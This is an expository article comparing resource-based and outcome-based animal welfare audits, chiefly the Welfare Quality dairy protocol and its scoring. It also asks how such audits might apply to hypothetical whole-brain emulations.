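# Resource-based and outcome-based welfare measures in audits of emulated minds

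## What a welfare audit measures, and what an emulated mind is

A welfare audit is a structured inspection that compares how a being lives, or how it fares, with a stated standard. Most experience with such audits comes from farms. An inspector on a dairy farm can measure a cow's stall to check what the farmer has provided, or watch the cow walk and look for a limp to check how the cow is faring.

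An emulated mind would be a brain copied into software. Nobody has made one, and no audit regime for them exists, but auditors would again have to choose between assessing the surroundings and assessing the mind itself. The people running the emulation could specify its surroundings in full, so an inspector could in principle know everything about them. Finding out whether the mind feels anything might be much harder. The evidence on how the two approaches perform comes from farms. For emulations there are only some published proposals and inferences from the farm case, and a finding about cows doesn't establish the same result for emulations, even if the reasoning seems to apply to both.

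### Measuring the stall and measuring the cow

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union's lawmakers, set out the vocabulary in its *Statement on the use of animal-based measures* (2012). Resource-based measures cover what keepers provide, such as space, feed, drinkers or bedding. Management-based measures cover what keepers do, such as how often they milk or whether they give pain relief when they castrate a calf. Outcome-based measures are those the inspector takes on the being itself, such as lameness, wounds, behaviour or choice. Farm researchers call these "animal-based", a term that fits emulated minds awkwardly because they have no animal body to examine.

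Resources and management both count as inputs. EFSA's scheme groups them with the animal's breed, sex and age, and the outcome is how the animal responds as it tries to cope with them. *Welfare of Farmed Crocodilians* (Hewitt and Small, 2021) makes the same distinction and counts pain relief during husbandry procedures as an input. The difference between resources and management matters mainly for checking. An inspector can measure a concrete floor on any day, but has to rely on the farm's records or staff to find out whether animals received pain relief last month.

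A measure's class depends on what it describes, not on whether the inspector touches the animal. Loose faeces on the floor of a pen are evidence of diarrhoea in the group, and EFSA counts them as an animal-based measure, along with automatic records of how much water the animals drink. By the same reasoning, a log of what an emulation did would be an outcome-based measure and a log of the rooms open to it would be an input measure, even if both were in the same file.

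For a long time regulators mostly chose inputs. EFSA noted in its *Scientific opinion on the use of animal-based measures* for pigs that animal protection rules usually dealt with risk factors in the environment or in farm practice, not with their consequences for the animal. This was reasonable because inputs are generally easier to record than an animal's responses and change less from day to day. Sometimes the link to welfare is also so well documented that the input can stand in for the outcome. EFSA gives the example of water, which is linked to thirst closely enough that an inspector who finds working drinkers need not test each cow for dehydration.

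### The Five Freedoms and the Five Domains

Whichever kind of measure inspectors use, they need a list of what to look for. Two lists dominate. The older one has its roots in Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964), an attack on intensive farming that led the British government to set up the Brambell Committee. As the Jeanne Marchig International Centre for Animal Welfare Education recounts in *Understanding the Five Domains Model of Animal Welfare*, the committee's report held that a farm animal should at least be free to turn around, get up, lie down, scratch and stretch its limbs. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, a British advisory body, later widened this into the Five Freedoms:

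1. freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition
2. freedom from thermal and physical discomfort
3. freedom from pain, injury and disease
4. freedom from fear and distress
5. freedom to express normal behaviour

Each freedom comes with a matching provision. The keeper secures freedom from thirst *by* providing ready access to fresh water, and freedom from discomfort *by* providing shelter and a comfortable place to rest. Other provisions include enough space, quick diagnosis and treatment, and company of the animal's own kind. The freedom is a state of the animal and the provision is an input, and using the word "by" assumes that the input produces the state.

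The Five Domains model began in 1994 as a way to grade the harm that research, teaching and testing procedures do to animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) describes the current version. The first four domains are nutrition, physical environment, health, and behavioural interactions with the surroundings, other animals and people. The fifth is the animal's mental state, which an assessor cautiously infers from evidence in the other four. For example, too little food suggests hunger, extreme temperatures suggest thermal discomfort, and an animal that cannot escape a threat is probably afraid.

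Mellor and colleagues put limits on that step. A sharp edge in a pen is a risk of injury, but the assessor needs evidence from the animal to establish that it is in pain. Likewise, a chance to forage counts towards welfare only if the animal takes it. They also grade harms from A to E instead of using numerical scores, which they say would imply more precision than anyone has. Where information is thin, the assessor may record only "present" or "absent".

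The domains sort welfare by topic, and each topic can have resource-based or outcome-based measures. Under "nutrition", for instance, an inspector might check the trough or feel the cow's ribs. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, a paper on using the model to assess positive welfare, describes all four feeding domains as inputs to the animal. This wording can mislead, because dehydration and sickness are conditions of the animal itself, and an inspector would detect them with outcome-based measures.

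### What would make something an emulation

The usual definition of an emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). An emulation is a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, that behaves in essentially the same way as the original when it runs. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a simulation, which reproduces the outward results, because an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

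They give a formal version too. Let a system have a state $x(t)$ that changes according to a rule $f$, given inputs $I$, and that produces outputs through a function $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own rule $F$ and output function $G$, simulates the first if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It is an emulation if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ once each state of the copy has been paired with one state of the original. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so no copy would track its original forever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

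*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could closely imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if someone asked it about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would draw on the actual memory or report that there was none.

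Fidelity is how closely an emulation reproduces the parts and dynamics of the original, which is separate from how lifelike its behaviour looks. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference in *The digital sphinx*. They took the wiring diagram of a nematode worm's nervous system, fed it sensory information from a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a real fly, and an inspector scoring its gait would have passed it, but it was by their own account biologically meaningless.

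A brain with no body or surroundings would have nothing to perceive or do, so an emulation also needs a virtual body and a virtual environment. The virtual body is a software model of limbs, muscles and sense organs, and the virtual environment is the software world around it. The interface connects both to the brain model by turning events in the virtual environment into activity of emulated sensory neurons, and emulated motor activity into movement. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the emulation and controls its environment, software and records. The interface has no obvious counterpart in a cowshed. A virtual stall could have deep straw in it, but the emulated cow would not benefit from lying on it if the interface passed no signal of softness to her sensory neurons.

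So far only partial models of small nervous systems exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worm models that reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body and fly models that predict the circuits behind feeding and grooming. Work on mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage. A startup's claim to have put a whole emulated fly brain into a virtual body, reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, doesn't change this much. Mineault (2026) says plainly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly.

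### Provision, functioning and experience

A welfare audit of a cow or an emulation can concern what the keeper or operator provides, how the being functions, or what it experiences. Experience here mainly means affective states such as pain, fear or pleasure, which feel good or bad to the being that has them.

| | Cow | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | stall, bedding, feed, pain relief | virtual environment, virtual body, interface, the operator's treatment of it |
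| Functioning | gait, wounds, time spent lying down | behaviour, choices, activity in the emulated neurons |
| Experience | pain on walking, comfort at rest | whatever it feels, if it feels anything |

Inspectors can observe provision and functioning, but they must infer experience. Inferring it from provision takes two steps, first from provision to functioning and then from functioning to experience.

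Farm audits ran into trouble by assuming that animals with the right resources will do well. As Sherwen, Hemsworth and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Animal Welfare Risk Assessment Process for Zoos*, that often doesn't follow, even under strict monitoring. Animals with identical resources respond differently because they differ in temperament and genetic make-up. A resource's effect also depends on the animal's existing condition. EFSA describes how a lame cow may lose out in the competition at the feed trough, eat a poorer diet and so run a higher risk of metabolic disease. She may also lie down for longer, which raises her risk of an udder infection if the stall is dirty. She could lose out at the trough even if it were as long as the rules require. Such weaknesses pushed European researchers towards protocols such as Welfare Quality, which rely mainly on examining the animals.

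Inferring experience from functioning has caused less practical trouble on farms. EFSA treats gait scoring as a measure of the pain a cow feels when she walks, and few inspectors would dispute this. But Mellor and colleagues recall that when the Five Domains model first appeared, many animal scientists did not yet accept affective states as a legitimate object of study, and one school wanted to assess welfare by biological functioning alone. Inferring pain from a limp looks safe now because a cow has nerves, a brain and an evolutionary history much like those of other mammals, including humans, who can describe their pain.

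An emulation lacks some of that support, because it would share the organisation of the original brain, at the level of detail its makers chose, but not the living tissue. *Replication Ethics (2017)* argues that even a working emulation of a human brain would not necessarily be conscious, unless one accepts functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role rather than its material. Studying the software more closely may not settle the question. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that people could know every component of a brain and every interaction between them and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

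So the farm reform can't simply be applied to emulations. Auditors who observe the cow instead of measuring her stall no longer have to infer how well she functions from what she is given, but they still have to infer what she experiences from how she functions. That second inference was tolerable for cows and may not be for emulations.

### Validity and reliability

How much weight an audit can put on a measure depends partly on its validity, the degree to which it reflects what it is meant to measure. Hewitt and Small asked a panel of experts to score possible welfare measures for farmed crocodiles, and 28 replied. Counting runts, the animals that fail to grow, got 92% of the maximum score for ease of use because runts are easy to recognise. It got less than 70% for validity as a measure of disease, because crocodiles can become runts for several reasons. EFSA also warns that a measure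 that works at one stage of the production cycle may not work at another.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements or different observers give the same result. If two inspectors watch the same cow walk and one scores her as sound and the other as lame, the gait score is unreliable. EFSA's remedy is to train observers against a common reference standard and to repeat the training at intervals.

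Reliability would probably be easy to establish for emulations. An operator could save an emulation's state, run it twice with the same inputs and random numbers, and get the same reading both times. No one can repeat a measurement on a cow this exactly. Validity is harder to establish, and EFSA's preferred method is to compare the measure with an independent assessment of the same outcome. This is feasible for lameness, since a vet can lift the cow's foot and look for the lesion. But nobody has yet described an independent assessment of what an emulation feels that doesn't rest on behaviour or processing, whose validity as measures of feeling is in doubt.

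## How the Welfare Quality protocols turn observations into a score

When farm researchers set out to inspect cows instead of stalls, they had to address validity and reliability on a large scale. Their best-known solution is the Welfare Quality protocols, which specify what an inspector observes on a farm and how to turn the observations into a score.

### Why European auditors turned to the animals

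From the 1970s, European conventions and later EU directives protected farm animals mainly by obliging farmers to provide things such as space, food and enrichment material. Veissier, Mounier and colleagues (2014), in *Animal-based indicators for welfare assessment*, call this an "obligation of means". A farm can meet it while its animals do badly. Two pens might have the same floor area and bedding, but in one the farmer scrapes away the manure every day and has the cows' hooves trimmed on time, while in the other he does neither and a third of the cows are lame. An inspector who measured only the floor and the bedding would give both pens the same mark.

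Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) cites such differences in management as a reason to avoid input measures where possible, along with differences between the animals, including their early experience.

Research that began in the 1970s, mainly in Britain, showed that animals have preferences and emotions that scientists can study, and in 1997 the EU's Amsterdam Treaty recognised animals as sentient beings. Veissier and colleagues also give a practical reason to assess the animal's condition. So many factors affect welfare that an inspector would struggle to check them all and add up their effects, whereas the animal's condition reflects their combined effect. But an inspector can't tell from a limp what caused it. The project's scientists therefore still saw a use for data on resources and management, which can help an adviser work out why animals are doing badly.

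The Welfare Quality project ran from May 2004 to December 2009 with EU research funding. About 200 scientists from 43 institutes and universities in Europe and Latin America took part, according to *Improving farm animal welfare* (Blokhuis, Miele and colleagues, 2013). They wanted a reliable way to assess welfare on farms and in slaughterhouses, partly to give shoppers clear information about the animals their food came from. Most existing schemes relied heavily on resource-based measures, but the team decided while writing its funding proposal to concentrate on the state of the animals. Its members visited 600 farms across Europe and produced protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry.

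In its 2012 statement, EFSA adopted the general approach but let assessors choose the animal-based measures that suit their purpose instead of setting a fixed list. Studying how flooring affects pigs takes a few focused measures, while judging a herd's overall welfare also requires records of health, fertility and production, because a short visit doesn't reveal enough. In its opinion on dairy cows that year, EFSA concluded that the Welfare Quality protocol covered most of the welfare outcomes of the main hazards, except those that an inspector has no time to observe.

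EFSA also noted that nobody had collected enough standardised field data to work out how strongly particular inputs affect particular outcomes. The EU's welfare strategy for 2012–2015 raised the possibility that outcome measures could complement rules about inputs, but did not propose replacing those rules.

### What the inspector looks at

The protocol for dairy cows starts from four principles, which divide into twelve criteria. Each criterion is meant to have at least one measure.

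| Principle | Criterion | Measures for dairy cows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of prolonged hunger | body condition | outcome |
| | Absence of prolonged thirst | number, cleanliness, flow and working order of drinkers | input |
| Good housing | Comfort around resting | time needed to lie down, collisions with stall fittings, lying outside the lying area, dirt on udder, flanks and legs | outcome |
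| | Thermal comfort | none yet | – |
| | Ease of movement | tethering, access to an outdoor area or pasture | input |
| Good health | Absence of injuries | lameness, hairless patches, wounds and swellings | outcome |
| | Absence of disease | coughing, discharges, laboured breathing, diarrhoea, cell count in the milk, difficult calvings, cows unable to stand, deaths | outcome |
| | Absence of pain from management procedures | removal of horns or horn buds, tail docking, use of pain relief | input |
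| Appropriate behaviour | Expression of social behaviours | head butts and other aggression | outcome |
| | Expression of other behaviours | access to pasture | input |
| | Good human-animal relationship | avoidance distance | outcome |
| | Positive emotional state | qualitative behaviour assessment | outcome |

Seven criteria are therefore based on the cows themselves and four on inputs. Welfare Quality classes deaths on the farm as an animal-based measure for dairy cows but a management-based measure for beef cattle, although the inspector gets the figure the same way for both, by asking the farmer or reading the records. The figures for difficult calvings and cows unable to stand also come from records or the farmer's own estimate, so an outcome measure can still depend on what the keeper reports.

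The visit follows a set order and begins after the morning milking. The inspector first tests how close the cows will let a person come, then watches the herd for up to 20 minutes for the qualitative behaviour assessment. For the next two hours, the inspector records coughs, aggression and the way cows lie down, working through the barn in segments of no more than about 25 cows. Clinical scoring comes next and takes about three minutes per cow. The resources checklist and the interview with the farmer take about 15 minutes each. The visit takes 4.4 hours for a herd of 25 and 7.7 hours for a herd of 200, and the inspector spends nearly all of that time assessing the animals.

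The inspector scores every cow in a herd of 30, 49 cows in a herd of 100, and 65 in a herd of 200. One way to choose the sample is to mark every nth cow in the milking parlour. The inspector uses the same cows for all the clinical measures, and if the herd lives in several groups, samples each group in proportion to its size. For dirt and skin injuries, the inspector examines one side of each cow and must choose the side beforehand so that a visible wound doesn't influence the choice.

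Inspectors train with photographs, video clips and practice on farms. They don't need to be vets, and they are not supposed to diagnose diseases or advise the farmer. For most measures they count events or put the animal into one of two or three categories, with 0 for good welfare and 2 for poor. The project's scientists designed the measures this way to minimise personal judgement.

### Lameness, avoidance distance and water

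To score lameness, the inspector watches a cow from the side or from behind as she walks in a straight line on a hard, level, non-slip surface. The inspector ignores turns, which change the gait of sound cows too. A cow scores 0 if she times her steps evenly and puts equal weight on all four feet. She scores 1 if an uneven rhythm produces a limp. She scores 2 if she is strongly reluctant to put weight on one leg, or if more than one leg is affected. The herd's result is the percentage of cows in each category.

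Cows kept tied in stalls can't always walk for the inspector, so they have a separate test. The inspector watches how the cow stands, moves her left and right, and watches how she shifts her weight and settles again. She counts as lame if she rests one foot more than the other, stands on the edge of a step, keeps shifting her weight, or avoids bearing weight on a foot as she moves. Researchers validated these signs against gait scoring, but the signs are less specific than gait scoring because a cow may also step from foot to foot when she is nervous, bothered by flies, or expecting food.

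An assessor who visits once can see how badly a cow limps that day but not how long she has been limping. EFSA holds that the size of a harm depends on both its intensity and its duration. It describes a proposal to plot intensity against time and take the area under the curve, which would distinguish the sharp, fading pain of a wound from the slow rise and fall of pain in an infection. An assessor would have to score the same cow repeatedly to draw this curve.

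The avoidance-distance test measures how willing cows are to let a person approach. It starts once at least three quarters of the herd are back in the barn after milking. The inspector stands two metres in front of a cow whose head is through the feeding rack and makes sure she has noticed. The inspector then walks towards her, taking one step of about 60 centimetres per second and looking at her muzzle, not her eyes. One arm is held out at 45 degrees, with the back of the hand facing her. The test ends when she backs off, turns her head aside or pulls it out of the rack, or when the hand touches her muzzle. The inspector estimates the distance between hand and muzzle at that moment to the nearest ten centimetres, and records zero for a touch. If a neighbouring cow reacted, the inspector tests that neighbour later.

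A cow that lets the inspector touch her adds nothing to the farm's penalty. One that withdraws when the inspector is within 50 centimetres adds 3, one that withdraws at between 50 centimetres and a metre adds 11, and one that withdraws at more than a metre adds 26. The procedure for approaching a cow is exact because the measure is her reaction to the inspector, and results would not be comparable if one inspector strode up and stared while another approached slowly.

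To assess water provision, the inspector examines the drinkers and only counts the cows. The inspector counts the water bowls in each pen, measures the troughs and checks that they work. To measure flow, the inspector fills a drinker to the brim and collects the overflow in a bucket for one minute. A bowl must deliver at least 10 litres and a trough at least 20. Supply is sufficient with one bowl for every 10 cows or 6 centimetres of trough per cow, and partly sufficient with one bowl for every 15 cows or 4 centimetres per cow. A drinker that works badly counts as half. The score then depends on whether the drinkers are clean and whether each cow can reach at least two of them.

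| Supply of drinkers | Clean, two or more per cow | Clean, only one | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 100 | 60 | 32 |
| Partly sufficient | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Insufficient | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When groups of cows get different scores, the farm receives the lowest score such that at least 15% of the cows are in groups scoring at or below it.

### Why some resource measures stayed

Welfare Quality kept resource-based measures for criteria where no animal-based measure was sensitive, valid, reliable or practical enough. Thirst is the clearest case because, according to the pig protocol, inspectors can detect signs of dehydration only in extreme cases, so a test based on them would miss ordinary thirst. The pigs' drinkers are a better guide because, as EFSA noted, the link between water supply and thirst is well documented.

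Farmers usually remove horns when cattle are calves, and an inspector who watches the adult cow years later cannot see how much it hurt, so the protocol relies on asking the farmer which method and drugs, if any, were used. The protocol also measures access to pasture in place of grazing and other natural behaviour, whether or not the cows use the pasture.

The scoring system needs at least one measure for every criterion, and *WAFA*, a guide to the method from INRAE, the French institute that helped develop it, says that the scientists accepted some measures expecting to improve them later. They had no measure for thermal comfort, so the calculation uses the better of the other two housing scores. This is generous, because a barn could be stifling in summer without losing any points under that criterion.

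If nobody can validate an outcome measure for what an emulation feels, an auditor who followed Welfare Quality's practice would fall back on resource-based measures. On a farm, auditors can use drinkers as a proxy for thirst only because researchers have studied the link in living animals. No comparable evidence connects a virtual environment with an emulation's feelings, so resource-based measures would have less support for emulations than for farm animals.

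### From measurements to a criterion score

Each criterion receives a score from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst situation an inspector could find on a farm, 50 is neutral and 100 is the best. Welfare Quality acknowledges that no gold standard exists for overall welfare and that nobody knows how much weight animals give to its different aspects. The project's scientists therefore asked experts to score imaginary farms and tuned the formulas to match their scores as closely as possible. The resulting points reflect the experts' judgment of what matters as well as the inspector's observations.

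To score "absence of disease", for example, the protocol groups symptoms into eight areas and gives each symptom an alarm threshold, the level at which the farm ought to adopt a health plan. Half that level triggers a warning. Suppose 6% of a farm's cows have a runny nose (alarm threshold 10%), 4% have diarrhoea (6.5%), and 20% have a milk cell count high enough to suggest an udder infection (17.5%). The farm gets warnings for runny noses and diarrhoea, and an alarm for udder infection.

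A warning costs 1 point and an alarm costs 3, so this farm has 5 penalty points out of a possible 24 (eight areas with an alarm in each). The formula turns this into an index $I$ on which 100 is best:

$$I = 100 - 100 \times \frac{5}{24} \approx 79$$

A curve then converts the index into the score. For values of $I$ above 65, with the published coefficients rounded, it is

$$\text{Score} = -154.24 + 7.6469\,I - 0.11317\,I^2 + 0.00062123\,I^3$$

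With $I = 79$ this gives a score of about 50, so the first five penalty points take away half the farm's marks. On a farm with a very sick herd, going from 19 penalty points to the maximum of 24 would take away only about 10 marks. The curve has this shape because the experts penalized the first signs of trouble in a healthy herd much more heavily than further deterioration in a bad one.

The method loses some information, because a symptom can't lower the score any further once it has passed its alarm threshold. A farm where 5% of the cows die each year gets the same alarm as one where 20% do.

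### How the method limits compensation

If the scores were simply averaged, a farm could make up for untreated pain with good results on disease. Welfare Quality combines criteria with a formula called a Choquet integral, which starts from the lowest score and gives only partial credit for anything above it. For the three health criteria, sorted from lowest to highest score, the principle score is

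$$P = S_{(1)} + \mu_{(2)(3)}\,(S_{(2)} - S_{(1)}) + \mu_{(3)}\,(S_{(3)} - S_{(2)})$$

Here $\mu_{(2)(3)}$ is the weight of the two higher-scoring criteria taken together, and $\mu_{(3)}$ is the weight of the highest-scoring one alone.

Suppose the farm above, with its 50 for disease, also scores 60 for injuries. It scores 28 for pain, because the farmer burns out the calves' horn buds without any drugs. The published weight for disease and injuries together is 0.42, and for injuries alone it is 0.11:

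$$P = 28 + 0.42 \times (50 - 28) + 0.11 \times (60 - 50) \approx 38$$

The plain average would be 46. If the farmer gave the calves both an anaesthetic and a painkiller, the pain score would rise to 75 and the health principle score to about 54, with no change in what the inspector observed on the cows. One answer about management can therefore change a result considerably, even in a protocol built around outcomes.

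The four principle scores decide the farm's overall class, again without averaging.

| Class | Every principle above | And at least |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | two above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | two above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | three above 20 |
| Not classified | farms that miss these minimums | |

The thresholds have a tolerance of 5 points, so a score of 50 does not count as significantly worse than 55. A farm that scores 85 on three principles and 12 on the fourth would be rated only "acceptable", although its average is 67.

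The lower levels of scoring still allow some compensation. Three warnings for disease lower the score as much as one alarm. The lameness calculation gives a severely lame cow a weight of 7 and a moderately lame cow a weight of 2, so seven moderate cases count the same as two severe ones. The class also describes the herd as a whole, so a farm can qualify as enhanced even if a few of its cows can hardly walk.

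Limiting compensation also means that a single low score can dominate. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*, report that the dairy scores were highly sensitive to the number and cleanliness of drinkers and not sensitive enough to disease. Under the published weights, a farm that is perfect except for dirty drinkers gets a thirst score of 32, which pulls its feeding principle down to 40 and rules out the top class. A farm that is perfect except that deaths have reached the alarm level of 4.5% a year gets a disease score of about 65 and a health principle score of about 73, and still qualifies as excellent. Few people would rank the second farm higher. Lardy and colleagues proposed a revised scoring model to bring the results closer to expert opinion.

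### Scoring emotional state

Most of the protocol's outcome measures concern functioning, but qualitative behaviour assessment is meant to capture affective states directly, including pleasant ones. The inspector chooses one to eight observation points that together cover the farm and watches how the cows move and how they interact with each other and their surroundings. Then the inspector finds a quiet spot and rates the herd as a whole on 20 terms, including "relaxed", "fearful", "playful", "bored", "happy" and "distressed". The inspector rates each term by marking a 125-millimetre line, where the left end means the quality was entirely absent and the right end means it dominated across all the animals.

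The distance of each mark from the left end, $N_k$, goes into a weighted sum:

$$\text{Index} = -3.40496 + \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k N_k$$

Pleasant terms have positive weights and unpleasant terms have negative ones. A full-length mark for "happy" adds about 1.8 to the index, one for "playful" adds barely 0.1, and one for "irritable" subtracts about 2.7. An index of zero corresponds to a criterion score of 50. The experts considered positive emotional state the most important of the four behaviour criteria, so these marks count heavily.

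The main objection is that the method relies on the inspector's impression of how the animals feel. Elsewhere in the protocol, inspectors count coughs or compare a leg with a photograph, but here they have to judge how happy a herd looks. Training might bring inspectors into agreement, but that would show that their ratings are reliable, not that they are valid. There is no independent check for contentment as there is for lameness.

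Expectations could also bias the ratings. Inspectors describe the bedding, enrichment and feeding system on the recording sheet before they rate the animals. An inspector who has just written "deep straw" may be more inclined to see the cows as contented, and the outcome measure would then partly reflect the bedding. Emulations would add a further problem, because a simulated body may look lively even when another animal's wiring diagram drives it. Tuthill and colleagues drove a simulated fly with a worm's wiring diagram, and inspectors might well have given it a high mark for "lively".

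The method still has some merit. A cow's posture, pace and attention to her neighbours may together reveal a tension that no single count would show, and people who work with cattle make such judgements every day. In 2009 the practical alternative was to leave positive emotional state unmeasured, as happened with thermal comfort. Audits would then have checked whether cows were sick, hurt or hungry, but not whether they were enjoying anything.

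## How well inputs predict outcomes on farms

A full Welfare Quality assessment takes about one day per farm, according to *Assessment time of the Welfare Quality protocol for dairy cattle*. That is a long time for a routine check, and Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues noted the protocol's low uptake when they proposed a shorter version in *Using expert elicitation to abridge the Welfare Quality® protocol*. Measuring a barn is much quicker. If barn measurements reliably predicted the cows' welfare, an inspector could skip most of the time spent observing the cows, so several research groups have taken both kinds of measure on the same farms and compared them.

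### Replacing observation with a tape measure

The most direct attempt to predict outcomes from inputs comes from Utrecht. In *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers* (2021), Van Eerdenburg, Di Giacinto and colleagues looked for features of the barn that could stand in for slow observations of behaviour. Vets at four large practices sorted their clients' farms into good, average and bad, and the researchers drew five of each from every practice, for a total of 60 Dutch dairy farms. Trained vets then carried out the full Welfare Quality assessment on farms they did not normally visit.

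Stall width was the best predictor, accounting for 63% of the variation in how often cows hit the dividers as they lay down ($r^2 = 0.63$). Cows in narrower stalls hit them more often. The distance from the neck rail to the kerb, which limits how far a cow can move forward as she lies down, accounted for only 24% of the variation in how long she took. To test the bedding, the inspector drops onto it knees first and notes how much it hurts. The result explained about 5% of the variation in the housing score.

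The team also dropped the long observation of social behaviour and used the avoidance-distance test instead, because the two correlated strongly ($r^2 = 0.83$). But the team reported a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in nine. With 60 farms, the p-value for such a correlation would be far below 0.001. Either the result rests on a handful of data points or one of the figures is wrong. Avoidance distance is itself an outcome measure, so this change saved time without replacing an outcome with an input.

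The resulting protocol, the Welfare Monitor, takes about an hour and a half on a farm with 100 cows. Inspectors still examine the cows for leanness, lameness, skin damage, dirt and disease. They can save time by examining fewer cows, since halving the sample changed the clinical scores by less than 10% on average.

The farmers received advice after each visit, and their later scores show a weakness of mixing inputs with outcomes. In April 2013, 23 of 59 farms were in the Monitor's lowest class, and by November none were. The average feeding score had risen from 37 to 73, and housing and behaviour had also improved. The average health score, which depends most on the cows' bodies, fell from 43 to 39 and was still only 42 in April 2015. Van Eerdenburg and colleagues concluded that their advice had improved welfare in several respects, but the health scores barely support this. The difference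 could have innocent explanations, since a farmer can improve a barn faster than a herd's health, and the feeding score covers body condition as well as drinkers. Even so, many farms moved up a class while average health did not improve.

Barns can also meet published standards and still leave cows at risk. De Boyer Des Roches, Lardy and colleagues (2019), in *Do International Commission of Agricultural and Biosystems Engineering (CIGR) dimension recommendations*, found that cows were at lower risk where stalls met some of the recommended dimensions, but that the recommendations for stall partitions and self-locking feed barriers still left cows at risk. An inspector who checked only compliance would have given farms credit for meeting any of these recommendations.

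Researchers had to observe cows in the stalls to learn which dimensions mattered. Auditors lack such evidence for emulations, and gathering it would presumably also require recording both a setting of the virtual environment and the emulation's response in many cases.

### An overall class that depends on drinkers

These comparisons use Welfare Quality as the standard, but its overall class is a poor one. It rated 52 of the 60 Utrecht farms "acceptable", five "enhanced", three "not classified" and none "excellent", although the vets had picked equal numbers of good, average and bad farms. On 18 of the farms, at least 10% of the cows were severely lame. The overall class had a correlation of 0.52 with the feeding score but only 0.04 with the health score, so the condition of the cows' legs, skin and udders was almost unrelated to the class their farm received.

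Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating the iceberg*, found the same imbalance in England and Wales. They fully assessed 92 dairy farms, then tried to predict each farm's class from fewer measures. The criterion for thirst, which inspectors score entirely from the drinkers, predicted the class correctly 88% of the time. Van Eerdenburg and colleagues report that 57 of the farms were "enhanced" and 35 "acceptable", so always guessing "enhanced" would have been right 62% of the time. Adding measures did not generally improve the predictions.

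Drinkers predict a farm's class mainly because they count so heavily in calculating it, which is no evidence that they predict the condition of the cows. In theory, an inspector could assess a farm in 15 minutes by looking at the drinkers. Heath and colleagues regarded this result as an unintended effect of the scoring and thought it damaged the system's credibility.

Van Eerdenburg and colleagues give an example of how badly the thirst score can go wrong. A farm with 100 cows and 12 good water bowls, one of them dirty, scores 32 out of 100. With only seven bowls, all clean, it would score 60. The Welfare Monitor averages cleanliness across the drinkers so that one dirty bowl doesn't determine the score.

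A protocol made up mostly of outcome measures can therefore still produce a verdict that depends mostly on an input. A new protocol could also match Welfare Quality's overall class simply by scoring drinkers the same way, so comparing the results for each principle separately is more informative.

### Short of water but not dehydrated

Andreasen, Sandøe and Forkman (2014), in *Can animal-based welfare assessment be simplified?*, compared Welfare Quality, which takes seven or eight hours, with a Danish Cattle Federation protocol of ten outcome measures, which takes about two. One observer applied both to 44 Danish dairy herds between October and March. They then compared how the protocols ranked the farms, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

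| Score | Original Danish protocol | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | −0.19 | 0.39 |
| Good housing | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Good health | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Appropriate behaviour | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Overall | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The extended version added six measures, changed three procedures and dropped two measures. Agreement improved partly because many of these changes brought in Welfare Quality's own measures or procedures. Given that overlap, agreement of 0.47 for the overall score is fairly low.

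The two protocols disagreed on feeding largely because they treated water differently. Eight farms ranked much higher on the Danish protocol, which did not assess drinkers, than on Welfare Quality, and seven of them had too little drinking space by Welfare Quality's standard. One had a group of 117 cows with enough trough space for 41. Yet none of the cows sampled on the seven farms was clinically dehydrated, and the observer saw no queues at the troughs.

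The standard may be stricter than cows need in the Danish climate. Andreasen and colleagues point out that mild weather may make it less important that cows can drink large amounts. The cows could also have been thirsty at times without becoming dehydrated. The study can't settle this, because it counted drinkers and checked the cows for physical signs of dehydration but had no measure of milder thirst. Andreasen and colleagues still recommended adding water provision to the Danish protocol.

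Outcome measures also gave conflicting results. On six farms, nearly every cow stood up without trouble, which earned a good housing score on the Danish protocol. But cows on the same farms were slow to lie down and hit the stall fittings between 38% and 69% of the time, which Welfare Quality treats as a serious problem. Anyone predicting resting comfort from stall dimensions would first have to choose which of these observations to use as the measure of comfort.

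### What a measure has to do well

Knierim, Winckler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Developing effective welfare measures for cattle* that testing each measure separately should replace debates over inputs and outcomes. They adapt their tests from laboratory chemistry, where a method must pass several checks before anyone relies on its results.

| Property | Requirement | Example from cattle |
|---|---|---|
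| Selectivity | The measure responds to what it is meant to detect and to nothing else. | Lame cows let people come closer, probably because moving hurts, so they look less afraid than they are. |
| Trueness | The result is close to an accepted reference value. | There is no reference value for fear of people, but calves that have had pleasant contact with people let them come closer than calves that have had unpleasant contact. |
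| Precision | Repeated measurements agree. | Two inspectors give the same cow the same lesion score. |
| Sensitivity | The measure picks up differences that matter, including mild problems. | Sunken eyes reveal severe dehydration but not ordinary thirst. |
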